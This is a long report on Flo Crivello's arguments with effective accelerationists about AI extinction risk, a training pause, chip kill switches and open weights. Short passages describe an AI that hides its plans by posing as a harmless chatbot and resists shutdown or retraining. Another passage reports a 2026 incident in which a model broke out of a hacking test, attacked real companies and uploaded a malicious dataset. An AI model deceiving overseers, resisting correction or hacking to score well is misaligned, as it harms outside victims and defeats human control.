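# Flo Crivello's disagreements with effective accelerationists over AI risk

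## Who is arguing, and what record there is

Flo Crivello is the founder and chief executive of Lindy, a company that sells AI agents, which are programs that take an instruction and carry out office work over many steps. On podcasts and on X (formerly Twitter), where he posts as @Altimor, he argues that advanced AI could kill everyone and that governments need to regulate it. Few of the many people in AI who would agree with him have as much in common with the effective accelerationists (e/acc), who want technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible and who oppose regulating it. Crivello shares their distrust of the state and most of their enthusiasm for technology. He disagrees with them, and with a number of founders and investors who hold similar views on AI risk, about whether the danger is real, whether anyone should slow AI down or withhold parts of it, and who would end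 up benefiting from regulation.

### Crivello's work and politics

Before founding his own companies, Crivello worked at Uber when, by his account, it was hiring about 800 people a month. He brought up Uber in both of his long interviews about AI risk and drew a different lesson from it each time.

The earlier interview is The Cognitive Revolution's *Lindy AI Founder Flo Crivello on Biden's Executive Order and AI Safety*, from early November 2023. Crivello told the host, Nathan Labenz, that he had seen cartels and regulatory capture up close at Uber. Regulatory capture is when companies bend the rules meant to restrain them, usually to keep competitors out. Crivello credited the economist Mancur Olson with the term "extractive institutions" for groups that would rather take a larger share of existing wealth than see total wealth grow. (The term is Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's, but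 the idea is recognizably Olson's. He called such groups "distributional coalitions.") Crivello counted unions, private firms and government bodies among these groups, and he thought the world was full of them.

In June 2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Feeling the AGI with Flo Crivello*, Labenz asked what to make of OpenAI, whose safety researchers were leaving. Crivello doubted that anyone had purged them. He attributed OpenAI's broken promises mostly to the chaos of growing that fast, which he remembered from Uber, and was not surprised that a chief executive would play hardball. But he also concluded that companies in such a race cannot police themselves, so his time at Uber gave him a reason to want regulators as well as a reason to distrust them.

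He calls himself a libertarian. When Labenz asked in November 2023 where else he was an accelerationist, he answered "pretty much everywhere." Cruise, a robotaxi company, had just taken its cars off the road across the United States after a single incident in California, and Crivello agreed with Labenz that this was infuriating. He compared it to the early law that required someone to walk in front of every motorcar with a flag. He also liked the US government's efforts to loosen immigration rules; his own citizenship interview had been the day before. He described himself as "largely in the e/acc camp," with an exception for advanced AI. Seven months later he told Labenz that he hated the state and regulation, and was asking for regulation only as a last resort.

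Crivello also shares some common ground with e/acc on physics. Labenz asked how literally he meant it when he called AI a new form of life, and Crivello said pretty literally. He reasoned that since the Big Bang, matter has organized itself into larger and larger wholes: particles into atoms, atoms into molecules, molecules into cells, and cells into animals with brains. He thought there was a case that this follows from the second law of thermodynamics, and he cited *Into the Cool*, a book on energy and life that he said e/acc people love to quote. Labenz remarked that Crivello was sounding very e/acc himself, and Crivello conceded that he was.

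Crivello then argued that nothing in the universe requires the process to stop at human beings, and that a being might exist that stands as far above people as people stand above bacteria. He thought silicon was a plausible way to build one, so he wanted humanity to manage the transition without being destroyed by it. He worries about AI because he expects a great deal of it, no less than the accelerationists do.

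His business gives him a stake in the matter too. In January 2023, a blurb in The Cognitive Revolution's *Empathy for AIs* still billed him as "Flo Crivello of Teamflow," an earlier company, but by that spring he was Flo Crivello of Lindy. As he explained to Labenz in June 2024, Lindy builds the layers around the large language models its agents run on, but not the models themselves. It adds a long-term memory, a planner, a step that checks the work, and connections that let the agent act through other software. When a user corrects an agent, Lindy stores the correction, and the agent searches its stored corrections before taking a similar step again.

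Crivello said in the same interview that he had once worried that OpenAI was the only company able to supply the models Lindy needed. He no longer worried because Google, Anthropic and Meta were also competing for his business with Gemini, Claude and Llama. His commercial interests are mixed. Lindy gains when models get better and cheaper, so a slowdown would presumably hurt his business, but a rule that applied only to companies training the largest models would not affect Lindy directly. His comfort with the market also rested partly on Llama, an open-weights model, meaning that Meta publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download. He wants Meta to stop doing that.

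### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism began on Twitter in 2022 around two pseudonymous accounts, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. Its name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and that has steered a good deal of money and talent into AI safety. In December 2023, Forbes identified the man behind the Jezos account as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and founder of the computing hardware startup Extropic.

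Much of e/acc's output consists of jokes and memes, which makes it easy to underrate. In a Twitter audio debate with the musician Grimes, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), an e/acc speaker admitted to "a shitposty memetic package" but insisted that there was something thoughtful at the core. The speaker added that a short tweet could never do justice to a subtle debate.

The core of e/acc starts from the same physics Crivello finds attractive. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to form structures that capture and use up more energy. E/acc writers see life, markets and machine intelligence as successive results of that tendency. On this view, the growth of AI follows a natural tendency, so holding it back is probably futile and certainly harmful.

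The remaining claims are closer to ordinary free-market argument. The segment titles of *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, a Moment of Zen podcast episode with both Jezos and Bayeslord, give a fair idea of them. Accelerationists argue that progress should come from the bottom up, from many independent builders, and that a world built this way is "anti-fragile," meaning that shocks strengthen it. They call AI safety "the wrong frame." They say fear of AI has "an unpriced opportunity cost" because people who dwell on what AI might destroy ignore the benefits lost to delay. They also cite nuclear power as a technology that fearful societies regulated almost out of existence.

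Accelerationists and Crivello largely agree that AI is powerful. They disagree about what follows from that, and e/acc can be bitter about it. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Fortune (2023) reported on the reaction online. Matt Parlmer, who runs a Michigan company called General Fabrication, wrote to "doomer people," a mocking name for those who think AI may cause human extinction. He said they had taken their shot with a ridiculous stunt and were about to be thrown out of polite company. The Jezos account replied that this had always been "their plan," and added, "Infiltrate. Subvert." Jezos was describing people worried about AI safety as a faction secretly working its way into companies. One of the best-known investors in Silicon Valley was among those who reposted the thread.

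### Marc Andreessen and two founders

That investor was Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the opponent Crivello answers by name. In June 2023 Andreessen had published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of about 7,000 words. It attacked "doomers" at length, as Gordon reported in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023).

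Crivello's tone toward Andreessen is sympathetic. In the November 2023 interview, he told Labenz that people like Andreessen had built up a "deep and justified hatred" of cartels and captured regulators, and that when they saw rules for AI coming, they concluded the same thing was happening again. Crivello thought this instinct was generally sound but wrong in this case, because AI was unlike anything that had triggered it before. The interview took place about two weeks before the Altman affair, and Crivello was not addressing Andreessen directly.

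Two other founders argued with Crivello in person. Amjad Masad founded Replit, which makes tools for writing software online, and Anton Troynikov founded Chroma, which makes a database for AI applications. Troynikov also discussed Andreessen's essay with him in a Twitter audio session, which the podcast Moment of Zen later released as *Marc Andreessen and Anton Troynikov on Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). The records of these debates do not describe either founder as an effective accelerationist, so this report treats their arguments as their own.

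### The debates, interviews and posts

The earliest debate on record took place on January 29, 2023, on the technology podcast *Moment of Zen*. The episode was billed as a "heated debate" with Masad, Crivello and Labenz, but the running order in Moment of Zen's *The AI moment, AI vs crypto* (2023) suggests that the quarrel over AI risk did not start there. No segment title mentions extinction or regulation. Crivello and Masad each gave their view of the AI moment, and the group discussed whether ChatGPT was a leap or a step, what AI would do to programming, and whether startups or incumbents would make the money. Masad thought AI was underhyped. The heated exchange came almost an hour and a half in, between Crivello and one of the hosts, Antonio García Martínez, during a segment on cryptocurrency.

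In March Crivello first appeared on *The Cognitive Revolution*, then a new podcast, to talk about Lindy. That month Labenz argued the case for AI safety in a debate with e/acc's founders, Jezos and Bayeslord, on *Moment of Zen*. Upcarta's 2023 listing dates the episode to March 11. It was the only long debate of the period between them and someone who took AI risk seriously, and Crivello did not take part.

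Crivello debated Troynikov at the end of March 2023, just after an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months, a proposal people soon called "the pause". Moment of Zen released the debate on April 1 as *AI open letter debate, "pausers", and what we're all scared of* (2023). The participants had recorded it the day before, according to The Cognitive Revolution's re-release, *AI open letter debate, pausers + what scares us*. It is the first of Crivello's dated debates with AI risk as its declared subject.

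The two long interviews followed. Crivello and Labenz held the first in the week that President Biden signed an executive order on AI and the British government hosted its AI Safety Summit. The order used a compute threshold, a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and the two men discussed it along with more drastic measures. *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that Crivello had been reading, prompted the second interview in June 2024. It predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, within a few years, and superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, soon after.

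These interviews are the best evidence of what Crivello thinks, but no accelerationist was there to answer him. Labenz is a fellow libertarian who shares most of Crivello's fears. He occasionally pressed Crivello on technical points, such as whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, really contained the makings of AGI, but he did not speak for the accelerationists. The transcripts also contain errors typical of automatic transcription. The June 2024 text, for example, has "last result" for "last resort," so a single odd word is weak evidence of what was said.

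Few of Crivello's posts on X, which might have filled the gap, can be retrieved. Labenz introduced him in November 2023 as increasingly outspoken on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects), and he was still posting about AI risk in the autumn of 2026. Searches have found no direct exchange on X between him and Verdon, Bayeslord, Andreessen or any other e/acc account. This is weak evidence that they never argued there, because X is hard to search from outside and people delete posts.

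One of Crivello's late posts shares a passage by another writer, probably from Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a blog essay of October 15, 2026. The essay rejects the theory that AI companies talk about extinction to raise their share prices or shut out competitors. If the passage does come from that essay, Crivello was still concerned with the suspicion he had attributed to Andreessen three years earlier, in his first long interview with Labenz on AI risk.

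## Whether fear of AI is justified or "doomerism"

In 2023, at least, Crivello expected AI to turn out well. In a podcast debate with Troynikov that March, which The Cognitive Revolution re-released, he put existential risk at "5 or 10%" and guessed that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for some twenty years, would say 99%. In November he told Labenz that a 10% chance of everyone dying was still reason to be very worried. His opponents mostly deny that anyone has shown the risk to be that high.

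### One bullet in a thousand chambers

Crivello explained the danger to Troynikov as a game of Russian roulette. The number of bullets in the cylinder stands for the chance that any one superhuman AI is lethal, and the number of trigger pulls stands for how many such AIs people run. Yudkowsky, as Crivello described him, thinks that five chambers out of six are loaded and that humanity is about to pull the trigger a million times. Crivello's own guess was one bullet in 1,000 chambers. He still expected many pulls, because computing gets cheaper so fast. He thought a model like GPT-4 would run on a laptop within one or two years and on a phone within about three.

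If each pull is independent of the others, the chance of surviving *n* pulls is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The risk grows quickly:

| Pulls of the trigger | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Disaster becomes more likely than not at the 693rd pull, and after a million pulls survival is virtually impossible. This is hard to reconcile with Crivello's overall risk estimate of 5 to 10%, which corresponds to only about 50 to 105 pulls.

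His hope for the first AGI reconciles his numbers. If the first pull goes well, he told Troynikov, the new AI might carry out a "pivotal act", safety researchers' term for a drastic step that stops anyone from building a dangerous AI afterwards. His examples were airstrikes on the chipmaker Nvidia and a change to Linux that would prevent computers from multiplying matrices, but he admitted that he did not know what the act would be. Most of the risk then depends on whether the first AGI prevents later pulls. If those pulls would make disaster nearly certain, a total risk of 5 to 10% requires 90 to 95% confidence that the first AGI will prevent them, and Crivello gave no argument for that much confidence.

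The assumption that each pull of the trigger is independent, on the other hand, probably overstates the risk. If one copy of a model is harmless, most of the others are too, so a million copies don't amount to a million fresh spins of the cylinder. Each new model is a fresh spin, and so is each new person who decides what to use a model for.

### Why an AI would turn on people

Crivello attributes the danger to instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent with almost any goal has reason to survive, gather resources, and keep anyone from changing that goal. People can switch an AI off or retrain it, so a superintelligent AI would have reason to treat them as a threat. In Yudkowsky's scenario, as Crivello described it, the AI rapidly improves itself, realizes that people would panic if they knew, and pretends to be an ordinary chatbot until it is ready to carry out its plan.

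Crivello found the logic persuasive but thought the safety camp had confused a model's goal with its learning process. Developers train a language model to predict the next word, and some people infer that a powerful enough model would have no other goal and might even wreck the world to make it easier to predict. Crivello said the human brain also learns partly by reducing surprise, but that is not what people want out of life. GPT-4 does not steer conversations toward predictable answers, and it will work on whatever goal a user gives it.

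His correction removes one reason to expect an AI with a bizarre, fixed aim. But it does not affect the argument from instrumental convergence, which also applies to sensible goals, including ones that users supply. This may be why he could reject part of the theory without changing his estimate.

Troynikov said the researchers who had spent years worrying about goal-seeking agents were unprepared for GPT, a text generator with no particular goal. He kept hearing that people in AI safety made better predictions than other researchers, but he had not seen testable predictions of that quality. Crivello agreed that most of the safety community's predictions had failed.

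Troynikov also complained that people kept changing their account of the danger. He had criticized Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory, obtains tiny factories, and uses them to kill everyone. He argued that a complicated plan can fail at many points, however clever the planner. People replied that the scenario was only an illustration and that the AI might do anything. Troynikov compared such an AI to Voldemort and argued that if it can do anything, nobody can estimate the risk or work out which defenses would help.

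Troynikov preferred to start from what an AI physically needs. He argued that a data center depends on electricity, cooling water and constant human maintenance, so people could simply stop providing them. Crivello replied that robots already exist and that what they lack is good software, which a superintelligence could write. Troynikov thought this badly underestimated the complexity of industry, which relies on tools ranging from oil refineries to electron microscopes, each built with other tools. He said the crux was whether intelligence alone is enough to manipulate the physical world arbitrarily, and he was "very strongly in the no camp."

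Troynikov made the stronger argument about present-day robots. But an AI's dependence on people protects humanity only if people notice the danger and agree to act, and in Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI works to stop them from doing so.

### People who would misuse it

Crivello and Troynikov agreed that misuse of AI is a danger. Troynikov said that thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of people would like to kill everyone on the call, and that giving them an excellent reasoning machine would make the world more dangerous. A would-be mass killer might no longer need a doctorate in biology. Troynikov also pointed out that the same machines would help everyone else solve problems. Crivello accepted that but expected a difficult period, since attacking often takes fewer resources than defending and attackers tend to adopt new tools first.

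By June 2024, misuse had become Crivello's main argument. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he could understand doubts about an AI going rogue, though he did not share them, but not doubts about misuse. He thought people dismissed all AI risk because they heard about the different risks together. If someone gives you compelling evidence that a killer is coming to your house tomorrow, then adds that a shark tornado is coming too, you will probably stop listening, even though the evidence about the killer is as good as before.

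The argument starts from what Crivello called an "invisible protection", an idea he credited to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Some people want to do terrible things, but few of them are capable of much. Education tends to socialize people and gives them better things to do, such as starting companies or trading stocks. The Unabomber, a mathematician who sent mail bombs, is memorable partly because he was an exception. With AI, people can have the capability without the education. Crivello thought it was wonderful that a 17-year-old could run the equivalent of a 10,000-person company from a bedroom, but someone who wanted to hurt people could do the same. Open-weights releases would make this even easier.

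Crivello was most worried about biology and computer security. In one scenario, hackers bring down the power grid, and with it banking, communications and the transport that brings food to cities. Engineers repair the systems, and the hackers bring them down again. He did not consider this an existential risk, but he thought people could starve.

According to Fortune (2023), Andreessen's essay accepted that AI makes cybercrime easier but argued that AI can also serve as a defense, for example through systems that let people prove that they and their content are real. Speaking to Labenz, Crivello countered that a technology may help attackers more than defenders, and that even if it helps defenders more, they may take longer to adopt it. He asked who would adopt it first, Bank of America and the California utility PG&E, or hackers in Russia. He thought the gap might be as long as a few years.

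Labenz responded by mentioning a paper, a day or two old, from Daniel Kang, a former guest on the podcast, that described a small team of AI agents finding and exploiting previously unknown software flaws. The paper gives only limited support to Crivello's first reply, since a defender could use the same agents to find and fix flaws. Crivello's second reply depends on large institutions taking years to catch up, but he gave no evidence that they would.

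### The same physics, a different conclusion

Effective accelerationists have a reason for optimism that does not depend on cybersecurity. Verdon treats intelligence as a product of thermodynamics. Crivello largely agrees, but the two differ on what that implies for humans.

Crivello told The Cognitive Revolution in November 2023 that a being the size of a planet or a galaxy might one day exist. That prospect does not guarantee a place for people. The second law of thermodynamics is equally compatible with a future in which humans flourish alongside machines and one in which machines replace them. To conclude that we should welcome where the universe is heading, an accelerationist must also assume either that the trend will be good for people or that its continuation matters more than they do. Crivello rejects the second assumption and thinks the first is uncertain.

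He also doubts that the trend is unstoppable. He told Labenz that accelerationists contradict themselves when they call progress inevitable and then warn that regulation will stop it. He gave North Korea and medieval Europe as examples of societies that had stopped progress, though historians of the Middle Ages would object to the second. An accelerationist could reply that progress is inevitable in the long run but that a country can still delay it, doing great harm. That reply is consistent, but it means that no one can work out from physics what to do this decade.

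*On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* reviews Verdon's debate with Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. The review credits Verdon with some excellent questions that lacked good answers, but expresses a wish that he would not "get too carried away with the physics metaphors."

Verdon also argues that stories of doom help bring about what they describe, because people build the futures they imagine. Accelerationists call this hyperstition. That may sometimes happen, but a frightening prediction can also prompt people to prevent what it predicts, so the argument does not show that warning about AI is a mistake.

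### Experts, doomers and deniers

Crivello's case is weaker when he appeals to authority. In November 2023 he told Labenz that Andreessen had once relied on experts too. As Crivello remembered it, Andreessen said in an interview sometime between 2017 and 2020 that neither he nor his audience knew anything about AI, and that those who did saw nothing to worry about. Crivello said that once the experts changed their minds, Andreessen stopped mentioning them and talked about regulatory capture instead.

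Searches have not found that interview. Andreessen discussed AI with Ferriss in 2016, in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*, but that was a year before the interview Crivello recalls, and nothing connects the two. The charge is unproven. If true, it would be awkward for Andreessen, because he told Ferriss how much he admired hedge fund managers, who love hearing that they are wrong and will reverse a trade when the facts change.

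In June 2024 Crivello went further, telling Labenz that there was now a consensus among AI experts and that the three or five most cited were all "ringing the alarm bell." He called those who disagreed "deniers" and said they should be "politely ignored," like people who deny climate change.

Leading AI researchers do not all agree that AI poses an existential threat. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Hinton and Bengio have both warned of catastrophe, but LeCun has not. At a public debate in June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the claim that AI research poses an existential threat, while LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it.

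Surveys suggest wide concern but not consensus. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). On most versions of the question, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the bottom of Crivello's range. That makes it hard to call his fear a fringe view. But about two-thirds of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, and individual estimates varied greatly. Unlike climate scientists, who can point to measured warming and an established cause, AI researchers are guessing about something that has never happened. Labenz, who shared Crivello's estimate of about 10%, called his figure "a total gut number" during the debate with Troynikov.

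In the same June 2024 interview, Crivello argued that governments spend money to guard against pandemics and nuclear war without first proving that either will happen, because a modest chance of a terrible outcome is enough. This argument does not require a consensus, and it works even if LeCun is right to be skeptical, as long as he cannot be sure. It also gives Crivello a reason to listen to skeptics, since how much to spend depends on how likely the outcome is.

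Accelerationists have been no more generous to their opponents. Andreessen called the fear of AI "hysterical" in an interview that Fortune (2023) covered, and compared it to the reaction to COVID and to the Salem witch trials. In his essay, he called the existential-risk position "non-scientific". Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) pointed out that many critics of Big Tech would partly agree with him on this, so doubt about extinction is not confined to accelerationists. In the March 2023 Twitter debate that diyhpl.us transcribed, one speaker worried about "cults forming and hysteria forming" around the conversation and wanted everyone to work on their rhetoric.

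A speaker can use "doomer" or "denier" to avoid answering an argument. Crivello has objected to this practice when he was the target. In July 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Lindy Teammate*, he told Labenz that his blog post on Chinese AI models had drawn about fifty insults, some from famous venture capitalists. He asked people to answer the argument and not question one another's intentions.

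### The latest statements

Crivello was much more alarmed by then. Earlier that month an OpenAI model had broken out of a test of its hacking ability, for which OpenAI had turned off some of the model's usual safeguards. According to the notes to the Cognitive Revolution episode, the model attacked real companies to steal the answers to the test, and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, by uploading a malicious dataset. Nobody had told the model to do this, and OpenAI paused training in response.

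The incident fits Crivello's version of the danger fairly well, because the model took harmful steps to reach an ordinary goal, doing well on a test. Troynikov could fairly answer that people found out and intervened. Stratechery's *The Copium Wars* lists an article that called the hack accidental and its lessons "more encouraging than people realize."

Crivello told Labenz that it was the most concerning incident so far and that some of his friends at the AI laboratories were panicking. "We have AGI," he said, "we're in takeoff, and we've not figured out alignment," meaning the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. If he is right about AGI, it came within the two to eight years he had predicted in November 2023. But in June 2024 he expected GPT-5 by the end of that year, and OpenAI did not release it until August 2025.

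The latest statement of Verdon's position found for this report is in an undated a16z crypto podcast debate, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for "d/acc", a more careful kind of acceleration meant to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. Verdon argued for e/acc, which the show's notes still describe as pushing progress as fast as possible.

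## Whether AI development should be slowed or restricted

Crivello feared AI but did not at first want to slow it down. In the spring of 2023 he argued against a six-month pause, mostly for reasons an accelerationist could have given. By the summer of 2024 he wanted to end open-weights releases and require companies to spend as much on safety as on training. He did not endorse the pause in any of the three interviews.

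### The letter he did not sign

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published a letter calling for a pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4. In the podcast debate that The Cognitive Revolution re-released, Crivello told Labenz and Troynikov that he had considered signing it.

His objections were practical. China would not pause. Six months would achieve little, because safety researchers had already had 20 years and he had seen no breakthrough. He also expected the pause to last. Americans were still taking off their shoes at airports, he said, because of a "temporary" response to terrorism. Six months would become 12, then 24, then 36, and the first AGI would come out of some random laboratory in Russia. (The airports dropped the shoe rule in July 2025, after almost two decades, so the example shows that temporary rules can last a very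 long time, though not forever.)

Crivello also worried about a "compute overhang." Unless the pause stopped Nvidia from making chips and Microsoft from building data centers, he thought, hardware would pile up and the next model would make a bigger and more dangerous jump. And he was glad that Sam Altman was ahead, rather than Elon Musk or China, because he thought everything depended on getting the first AGI right.

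Labenz replied that anyone who put the risk at 5 to 10% should sign, and could attach a statement of what they would prefer. He saw no way for the world to be worse off in six months. Perhaps five organizations could train something bigger than GPT-4 in that time, and everyone else could keep using what already existed. He worried about how unpredictable the next model would be. In one test, a person takes a bet at excellent odds and loses, and the model has to say whether taking it was a mistake. OpenAI's models had become worse at this as they grew, until GPT-4 suddenly got it right almost every time. Labenz wanted the laboratories to stop voluntarily, without government involvement.

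Crivello thought a pause might raise the risk, and a 10% risk is a reason to sign only if a pause would lower it. Troynikov added that the people who agree to stop are the ones who care about safety, so a pause gives time to those who don't. Labenz also weakened his case by admitting that, if he ran a laboratory, he would most likely decide to wait again after the six months, which was what Crivello feared.

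Crivello's objections to the six-month pause are hard to reconcile. He argued that six months was too short for safety research, which is a reason for a longer pause, but he also opposed the pause partly because it might be extended. He later said that if he ran a laboratory and his safety team asked for six months, his answer would depend on whether they had a roadmap. Troynikov said that with a roadmap he could probably wait too.

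People still disagree about whether a pause would end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum and that a pause would probably bring an "AI winter." Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, compares this worry to that of someone on fire who refuses to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it.

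### Chips, not applications

By November 2023 Crivello was willing to have the government involved. President Biden's executive order required companies to notify the government and share safety test results if they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, about five times what outside estimates gave for GPT-4. Crivello told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that the order had pleasantly surprised him. He said he had feared that elderly politicians would demand a report from anyone who installed Microsoft Office in their AI.

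He also saw loopholes in the limit. Better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computation, and he expected researchers to find other ways around it. Labenz mentioned proposals for a threshold that would fall over time.

Crivello's own views imply a larger loophole, which he did not mention. He believed that GPT-4 already contained the core of an AGI and that the remaining work was engineering outside the model. If so, someone could build an AGI without training a model near the threshold. The companies to watch would then include those doing this engineering, such as Lindy.

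Crivello wanted to regulate the hardware. He told Labenz that reports from companies would not solve alignment and that people would eventually have to discuss a kill switch. He proposed putting a small receiver in every data-center GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs large models, so that a central authority could broadcast a signal to shut them all down at once. GPS receivers, which already pick up signals from space, cost about a dollar. Laptops and phones would keep working, but they would eventually become as powerful as today's data-center chips, so he thought the switch would give safety researchers only a few more years. He had seen little work on how to build it, and he admitted that a superintelligence might hack the satellites first.

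The plan is conceivable because so few companies make advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and Nvidia designs most of those used for AI. Crivello said a regulator could target any one of the three. He was not proposing to stop chips from improving altogether, but he thought even that would not derail civilization.

Many people in the industry would rather regulate applications, for example by applying medical rules to medical AI. Crivello objected that a thousand startups, or any kid in a garage, can build an application. He also compared AI to weapons, arguing that it makes sense to sell forks to everyone and punish people who stab each other, but that the same approach makes less sense for AR-15 rifles and none for enriched uranium.

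This view is convenient for Crivello, who sells applications. The argument is a good one when applied to catastrophes, since punishment afterwards is no use, but it is much weaker for ordinary harms such as bad medical advice, which depend more on how people use a model than on its size. Using the switch would also affect Crivello's own company, Lindy, because its agents run on models in those data centers.

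He had also changed his mind about China. In March he had cited it as a reason not to pause, but in November he told Labenz that countries can coordinate when only a few are involved and they deal with each other repeatedly. If China refused, the United States could sell it only chips with the kill switch inside, or none at all. However, Chinese companies such as Huawei design their own AI chips, and a foreign kill switch would give Chinese buyers a strong reason to prefer them.

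### What he wanted by June 2024

In the June 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz asked whether it was time for people to chain themselves to OpenAI's fence. Crivello said he would choose Meta's instead. His first demand was that companies stop releasing open weights.

He argued that nobody knows what a model can do when it is released. Microsoft researchers had taken a while to work out the prompts that let GPT-4 beat models trained specially for medicine. A model already on thousands of computers might have an equally well-hidden ability to hack, and Meta could not take it back. Crivello thought the usual arguments for open source did not apply to AI models. Programmers can read source code to find flaws, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, and anyone who downloads a model can easily train its safeguards out of it. Customers can customize a model through the company's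 own servers.

Labenz pointed out that outside researchers had used Meta's Llama models to study how AI works internally, and that they could not study advanced abilities in models too small to have them. Crivello suggested giving researchers access under secure conditions, as the Manhattan Project had done with its physicists.

Crivello wanted a Manhattan Project for alignment in any case, funded with tens of billions of dollars. He also suggested that the law require companies to devote as much money and computing power to alignment as to training, so that alignment would get half of the combined total. OpenAI had promised its alignment team 20% of its computing power but, by Crivello's account, had not kept the promise. A regulator would have to decide what counts as alignment work, which would be hard because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

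Crivello suspected that more money would not help alignment much. His proposal was odd, given that he had recently asked what safety researchers would do with another six months. The most likely explanation is that his opinion of the field had improved. In November he had called Anthropic's technical work on safety "absolutely brilliant."

Labenz feared that a government project would turn into a race with China. The original Manhattan Project gives that fear some support, since it began as a race against Germany and continued after Germany surrendered. Crivello replied that even without China, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would race for the money. He said that even $10 trillion would be cheap for automating all knowledge work.

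Crivello also spoke up for SB 1047, a bill then before the California legislature. He told Labenz that, whatever people thought of its details, it was the kind of conversation they needed to have. The Astral Codex Ten post *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* explains that developers would have had to test large models for abilities such as causing more than $500 million in damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If a model could do that, its developer would have had to show that safeguards would prevent it.

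Opponents thought the bill's real target was open source. *Block SB 1047* said the bill went out of its way to target it through the rules for derivative models, which are altered versions of a released model. Mozilla (2024) warned of serious harm to the open-source ecosystem. The Astral Codex Ten post listed the claim that the bill would literally ban open-source AI among the "dumb" objections. Crivello would not have objected to such a ban. He was not the only technology enthusiast on the bill's side. Elon Musk endorsed it, and *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* recalls that his endorsement was useful against the charge that the bill was the work of nanny-state Democrats.

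Crivello still did not ask for an immediate halt. He told Labenz he was comfortable with scaling computation by another two or three orders of magnitude, or 100 to 1,000 times, but not by six or ten. He asked Labenz to imagine a pile of laundry detergent that produced gold faster as it grew, but would blow up the earth at some unknown size, and where people would always want to add a little more.

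He did not expect his proposals to pass. He thought there would first have to be "a 9/11 of AI," and he hoped it would not be too bad.

### The accelerationist reply

Verdon responded at length to proposals of this kind in an interview on physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, recorded in 2026 at a conference in Berkeley. He began with the benefits people would lose through delay. He said AI could lengthen lives and improve almost every system people depend on, and because it also helps to invent other technologies, he thought nobody could even estimate the loss from "killing AI in the womb."

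About 60 million people die each year, or 30 million in six months. If advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, delaying it by six months would, by a rough estimate, result in 3 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.04 percentage points would save about as many lives on average. That reduction is less than a hundredth of the risk Crivello estimated in 2023. Even if AI would prevent every death, the pause would need to remove only about 4 to 8% of that risk to offset the deaths from the delay.

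A six-month pause would delay AI's benefits, but that loss is fairly easy to outweigh if the pause makes AI any safer. The accelerationist argument is much stronger against a pause that never ends, which is the kind Verdon's own example involved. He imagined two copies of Earth, one that accelerates and one that enters a technological dark age and has no defense when an asteroid arrives.

Accelerationists cite nuclear power to show that this can happen. According to *Ben Horowitz and others are spreading a regulation is bad*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz drew the same lesson. Nuclear power is the best answer to Grace, since it was valuable and many countries still turned away from it. But the example leaves out nuclear materials such as enriched uranium, Crivello's example, which governments restrict with little complaint.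 Verdon detests comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, because weapons only destroy while intelligence also creates. That is a fair objection to treating AI exactly like uranium, but the comparison with nuclear power is also inexact.

Verdon proposes competition instead of regulation because people in a market can try many more ideas than a central authority can. Hsu suggested that worried people would accept this variety if they could rule out the very worst outcomes. Verdon replied that they couldn't do so without also losing breakthroughs, which come from the extremes too. He is right when regulators can't tell a dangerous experiment from a promising one, but sometimes they can. For example, a country can ban private uranium enrichment and still have plenty of startups.

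Verdon thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in capabilities, which would let one company or country dominate the rest. He wants open source to spread AI widely, although he concedes that it is not perfect. Crivello fears that this spread would arm people who want to do harm.

Verdon also argued that stopping AI everywhere would require a world government. Hsu said that if Singapore alone kept building, it would win. Verdon said the authorities would therefore have to watch "every ounce of compute," and that a body with that much power would attract the people least fit to hold it. He proposes a "Second Amendment" for AI computing, an idea he had already discussed in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

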